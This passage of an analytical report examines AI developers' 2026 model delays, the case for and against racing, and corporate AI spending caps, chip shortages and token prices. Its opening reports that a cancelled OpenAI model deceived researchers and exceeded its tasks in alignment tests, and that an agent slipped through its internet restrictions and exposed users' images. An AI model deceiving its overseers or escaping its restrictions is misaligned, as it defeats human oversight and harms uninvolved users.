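The pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna a few weeks later (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and was meant to do more complex work with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026).

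On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the new model was more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. The persistence and the unauthorised behaviour were probably related, since an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to bypass a restriction.

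OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models after it cancelled one. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the firm's index, though only selected users could try the model. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), also by Artificial Analysis, ranked Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI was back in the top two within two months of the cancellation.

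OpenAI later disclosed that it had also paused the training and testing of its most capable model in September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The site, citing TechCrunch, linked the pause to several incidents. In one, an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. OpenAI did not say how large the disadvantage was, and its quick return to the top of the rankings suggests it was modest.

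### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and says that no incident prompted the delay. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and related projects, and customers kept the current models (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

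Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Parekh notes that Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Some of the gap may be caution about an untried rule, but it is also a rough measure of how much competition limits a company that wants to slow down.

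### Safety, cost or commercial advantage

Companies withhold models for several reasons and tend to publicise the one that sounds best. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would lead the company to release the model. If cheaper chips would, the reason is cost. If a rival's release would, the reason is probably commercial advantage. A company withholding a model for safety should wait until it has a working safeguard or a good test result, whatever its rivals release.

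OpenAI hid the full written reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model that showed its reasoning, and within weeks OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning. Competition usually ends commercial withholding in this way. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from outside developers in July 2025 because a newer model did similar work far more cheaply.

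By the same test, the gpt-oss delay seems to have been for safety, since OpenAI did not rush to release the model the week Kimi K2 came out. The decision to replace GPT-6.1 Astra also passes, because launching it on time would have been the easier commercial choice.

Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic said it wanted better safeguards before offering models of that kind to everyone, but the model was also expensive to run and the company was short of computing power that spring, so both reasons may have applied. Gemini 4 Carbon's first users could have been safety testers, favoured customers or as many people as Google's chips could serve, so the restriction alone is not evidence of restraint. A limited launch can even help a company's sales, because the company can take first place in the rankings without having to serve everyone who then wants the model.

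### Does stopping hand the lead to someone worse?

Developers' main reason for not stopping alone is that less careful rivals would take over. Amodei repeated this argument in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that a careful leading company improves the others. For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

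The early cases of ChatGPT, ElevenLabs and Kimi K2 support part of this argument, since they show that a rival will often supply what a careful company withholds. But the argument also requires the rival to be less careful. Every company can say that about the others, and they cannot all be right. The argument fails for the least careful developer, which has no less careful rival, and outsiders have trouble telling which developer that is. Mowshowitz (2026) also objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

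Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't go far enough to justify racing. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if a careful company is the first to build a very powerful AI and 15% if a careless one is.

| What the careful company does | Its chance of being first | Risk if it is first | Risk if the careless company is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0% | n/a | 15% | 15% |
| Keeps pace | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
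| Races, and both companies cut corners | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Races, and nobody cuts corners | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7% |

Stopping is the worst choice in this example. Whether racing beats keeping pace depends entirely on whether it makes the companies less careful. Recent race models and experiments suggest that it does, as does the hurried launch of ChatGPT. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says in a footnote that a company can pull others towards safer practices without being the leader, though less strongly, which weakens the case for being first.

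A company that is ahead can also use its lead to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, so fear of authoritarian states cannot explain why Anthropic limited the pause to six weeks. It is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. In the short run, the strongest pressure comes from companies under the same government, whose leaders say they want to slow down too.

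A small delay may grow once AI speeds up research. A company six weeks behind a rival that progresses 20% faster would fall a further two and a half months behind over a year. This could make a strategy of keeping pace unstable. It is also a good reason to limit the use of new models in research before limiting anything else, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does.

Companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reported that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. An agreement to slow down is legally awkward, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of competition-law cases may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public.

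Measuring capability is another obstacle. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested basing the steps on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still pull ahead.

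### When customers reward a delay

Holding back a model costs its developer less if customers prefer the one released later. Suppose a firm gives an AI agent 1,000 small jobs worth $20 each. The old model finishes 850 and a new one finishes 900, so the new one earns the firm $1,000 more. But if the new model also oversteps its instructions in five jobs, by deleting a file or emailing a client, and each mistake costs $500 to fix, the firm loses $2,500 and is better off with the old model. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of this kind. OpenAI may have lost little by cancelling it, and if so, the decision was closer to ordinary quality control than to restraint.

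In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of its delay. This is weak evidence that investors did not react badly to the delay, because the shares had fallen below $83 the week before and had already gained some 10% since then.

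Customers reward only some kinds of caution, however. They notice when an agent deletes their files, but not when a model gives a stranger useful advice about a virus. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face harmed companies uninvolved in the test, and a customer choosing between two chatbots has no reason to pay more for the one that would not have done it. Buyers' demand for reliability can therefore give developers a commercial reason to spend a few weeks on alignment work to improve an agent's honesty and obedience, but not to protect the model's parameters from theft, which was one of Anthropic's two reasons for waiting until January.

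## Shortages, spending caps and falling prices, 2026

Other companies besides AI developers also limited AI in 2026. Companies that in the spring had urged staff to use as much AI as possible were capping its use by June, while suppliers ran short of chips and turned some demand away. Then token prices fell, and by late November some chip rents were falling too. If competition prevents rationing, shortages should attract new sellers, and firms that cap AI should fall behind competitors or drop their caps. New sellers appeared, though the shortage lasted most of the year. The caps are harder to interpret, because they mostly limited spending that had not yet been shown to be worthwhile.

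### The contest to use the most tokens

Early in 2026, managers at several large companies began to treat heavy AI use as a sign of a good employee, a fashion known in the industry as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's Jensen Huang said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*. Ramp estimates in *The tokenmaxxing comedown* that average monthly spending on tokens had already grown thirteenfold in the year to January. It bases its figures on spending by the more than 70,000 American businesses whose company cards and bills it handles.

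At Meta, an employee built a dashboard that ranked the 250 heaviest AI users. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) report in *TokenBudgeting*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. One person used about 280 billion, roughly 400 times the average across the company's 85,000 employees. At the average price that Ramp's customers paid in March, that person's tokens would have cost about $320,000. Some employees had AI agents do research for hours just to climb the rankings. Amazon also ranked staff by AI use, then scrapped the ranking after people gamed it and drove up computing costs, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

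Ranking by token use rewards spending whether or not it produces anything useful. Fear of falling behind can evidently push a firm to spend past the point where AI pays for itself, a cost the rivalry argument usually leaves out.

### Caps on spending

Uber ranked its teams by how much they used AI tools, and by April it had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, on the link between the extra use and better features for customers: "That link is not there yet." Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not surprised by the overrun, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before coding agents became popular.

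Other companies had the same problem. Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain told the Inquirer that her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At that pace, a company that had set its annual budget at January's rate would use up its budget in early June.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Employees can ask to exceed the limit (PYMNTS, *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*). Walmart capped the use of its in-house agent, and AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. An engineering leader at the data company Databricks said its engineers' AI budget was still unlimited. Databricks also sells a tool for capping staff spending on AI, so it presumably doesn't oppose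 caps but thinks its own engineers' use is worth the cost.

Huang and colleagues interviewed more than 50 companies that buy AI and found that most had a hard spending cap, but the companies did not agree on the right amount. The table shows some of their cases, along with Uber and Databricks.

| Employer | Monthly limit per person |
|---|---|
| Large US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
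| Large drug company | $500 |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 for junior staff, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, as a guideline |
| Uber | $1,500 for each coding agent |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |
| Databricks (engineers) | None |

At many of these organisations, most employees spent far less than the cap. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Huang and colleagues cite, Claude Code use averages $150 to $250 per developer a month, and only a tenth of users spend more than $30 a day. Spending $30 on each of 21 working days comes to $630, less than half of Uber's limit for one tool, so Uber's cap restrains a small number of very heavy users. The defence manufacturer's $250 cap is much tighter, and some of its heaviest users reached it in four days.

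Huang and colleagues think the stories from Uber and Meta exaggerate the trend. They blame the waste on poor incentives and lax oversight, not on a lack of useful work for AI. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue. Its team also met some of the interviewees at a Databricks conference, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts.

Most firms spend too little for a spending cap to affect them. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Uber's cap for one tool comes to $18,000 a year.

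### What a $1,500 budget has to save

Willison notes that the median software engineer at Uber in the United States receives about $330,000 a year in total pay, or $165 an hour over 2,000 working hours. For Uber to break even, an engineer who uses $1,500 of tokens a month has to save just over nine hours of work in that month, or between 5% and 6% of working time. At a company where an engineer costs $75 an hour, the engineer has to save 20 hours, or 12%.

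How hard it is to save nine hours depends on how much AI speeds up the work. If it raised output per hour by 15%, as it did for customer-support agents in the best-known workplace trial, the engineer would have to work with it for about 61 hours a month. If it tripled output, as people told METR it did for them, four and a half hours would be enough. Either way, the engineer has to spend the saved hours on something worth $165 an hour, which is what Macdonald doubted.

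A budget can pass this test and still be too big. Suppose the first $200 of tokens saves an engineer eight hours a month and the remaining $1,300 saves two more. The full budget saves ten hours, worth $1,650, so the company comes out $150 ahead. A $200 cap would put it $1,120 ahead, because the last $1,300 saves only $330 worth of time. A competitor would gain no advantage by leaving its budget uncapped.

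But another engineer might save 20 hours with the same $1,300, and a uniform cap sets the same limit for both. A large American airline in the SemiAnalysis interviews avoids this by tying each project's token budget to its expected revenue. This works for projects with identifiable revenue, but much less well for a team that maintains the company's internal software.

### Sellers without enough chips

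In the same months, sellers were limiting AI use because they could not meet demand. In March the blogger Alderson reported that Anthropic's claude.ai had been up 98.92% of the time over 30 days, equivalent to nearly eight hours of downtime. Anthropic also cut customers' quotas at peak hours. OpenAI shelved its video generator, Sora, partly to free computing power for other products, according to Ojha's *The Compute Crunch*. In April the newsletter FutureParty reported that the cost of renting Nvidia's current-generation Blackwell chips had nearly doubled.

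Even very large customers ran into limits. In June, Google restricted Meta's use of its Gemini models because it did not have the capacity Meta wanted, according to a Financial Times report cited in Constantin (2026), *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*. Meta, which had been using Gemini to find harmful content and scams, told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved more of the work to its own model, Muse Spark. The shortage explains the restriction better than Google's possible motive to serve an advertising competitor badly, since Google restricted other customers too and was itself renting chips from SpaceX. Very few of Google's other customers could fall back on a model of their own.

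Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing about 3.4-fold. It based its capacity estimate on the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model at the time.

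A chip first reads a request, which is mostly arithmetic, then writes the answer, which mostly requires moving data out of memory. The researchers calculated how long each stage would take and checked the results against 111 test runs. The chips in those tests reached about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, so the researchers scaled their estimates down. They estimated 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests and 500 million for very long ones, such as those coding agents make when working on a large program.

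Demand could be estimated roughly in several ways. If all the programmers who use AI every day, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as Meta's staff did or as Apple allows some of its engineers to, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

The two ranges overlap too much to show whether there was a shortage in May. The growth rates are more informative. If they continued, demand would nearly triple relative to capacity every year, eliminating even a sixfold surplus in about 20 months. But part of the growth in demand was a response to falling prices, and the Meta figure comes from the month of the dashboard, when employees were using tokens for show. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain.

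### Cheaper tokens

The average price that businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Epoch AI had expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models.

Sellers caused part of the fall by cutting prices. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and that Anthropic also cut prices. Buyers caused the rest by moving to cheaper models. A travel-technology company in the SemiAnalysis interviews changed its staff's default from Opus, then one of Anthropic's most expensive models, to the mid-priced Sonnet, though staff could still choose Opus. Among Ramp's customers, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% in about a month.

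This second cause makes the 41% a poor measure of how much cheaper any one model became. If a company moves half its tokens from a model that costs $2 per million to one that costs $0.50, its average price falls by 37.5% even though no seller has changed a price. Agents also use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of a task fell by less than the price of a token.

Customers were also slow to buy the best model on sale. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in the summer, cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. If firms had to match their rivals' AI, more of them should have bought it right away.

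Prices kept falling in the autumn. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average token price had dropped another 21% in a month, while total spending on AI rose 1.65%. If the two figures describe the same purchases, businesses used about 29% more tokens. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price fell 39% in November and spending rose 8%.

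These figures give a rough check on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1, spending on an input that is a small part of costs stays level as its price falls. The figures for the two months imply elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.2, which would mean that neither a shortage nor a glut of AI changes a firm's costs much. But AI use was growing anyway, and any growth not caused by the price cuts makes the true elasticity lower than these estimates.

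### Chip rents

Chip rents began to fall later than token prices. In November SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, Google and others, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, Parekh reports. Large customers were already paying about that much, so small ones had been paying at least 25% more. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

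凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract rents for two Blackwell models fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis attributes this to new supply, not weaker demand. For most of the year, the biggest AI companies had reserved nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, which left few for start-ups that wanted shorter leases. Nvidia and several partners are now adding more than 600 megawatts of computing capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3,000 megawatts and plans to offer short leases too.

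Rents did not fall for every kind of customer. Elon Musk said that clusters of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, but that rents for some tightly connected clusters were rising significantly, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Developers need these to train large models. Musk has chips to rent out and reason to talk up their price, but SpaceX was also asking to rent chips from others to run its own model, Grok. Rents for the B200, another Blackwell model, were 48% higher in late November than in late August, despite a recent dip.

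Token prices could therefore fall while chips were scarce. Over those three months, by Parekh's figures, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% while B200 rents rose 48%. A company that rented B200s at market rates and sold tokens at Anthropic's prices would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. Better software and smaller models can provide some of that increase. Large developers also have long contracts that shield them from market rents for a time.

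### How competition affected each limit

The year's limits took all three forms of rationing, but none of them clearly involved restraint.

| Limit | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's and Walmart's caps | Quota | Thrift |
| Cheaper default models for staff | Quota, in a mild form, since staff can usually opt out | Thrift |
| Anthropic's lower quotas at peak hours | Quota | Too few chips |
| Google's limit on Meta | Quota | Too few chips, most likely |
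| OpenAI's shelving of Sora | Withholding | Partly thrift, since the chips were worth more elsewhere |
| Higher chip rents in the spring | Price | Too few chips |

The caps are weak evidence that companies can limit their use of AI without harm, though they are sometimes cited as proof, because Uber capped spending that its chief operating officer could not connect to better products. The new limits also did not reduce spending overall. In Ramp's figures, monthly AI spending per employee rose at every level between July and October.

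| Firms, by AI spending per employee | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | $650 | $801 |
| Top 1% | About $8,000 | $10,200 |

The exact growth in spending by the top 1% is uncertain because the group is small, Ramp often revises its figures, and many engineers take holidays in summer. But firms that thought AI was profitable evidently kept buying more. The rivalry argument still holds in a modest form, that few companies will refuse AI they know to be profitable. The stronger claim that every company must match its competitors' use does not fit a market in which the median firm spends about $16 a month per employee and the top 1% spend 600 times as much. The gap might close if the heavy users start taking customers from the rest, but the spending figures don't show whether this has happened.

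Competition did more to relieve the shortage than to prevent it. High rents gave SpaceX and others a reason to build. JPMorgan, as quoted by Parekh, expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX's AI business is also competing for customers, and the share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose from about 4% to 6% in October. Sellers with market power were cutting prices by late summer, though they could have tried to keep them up.

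Relief still took most of a year, and in the meantime access to chips depended more on financing than on usefulness. A large AI company could sign a five-year contract, while a start-up with a better use for the same chips had to pay the higher rent or wait. Altman had warned of something close to this in March, when he said that a shortage would leave AI to the rich.

Some of the relief came from a government limit rather than competition. SemiAnalysis counts about 300 megawatts of computing capacity that became available because the American export rule of November forced its owners to replace foreign customers. That is half as much as Nvidia and its partners are adding for short leases, so part of the apparent glut for American start-ups is capacity that other companies, many of them Chinese, can no longer rent.
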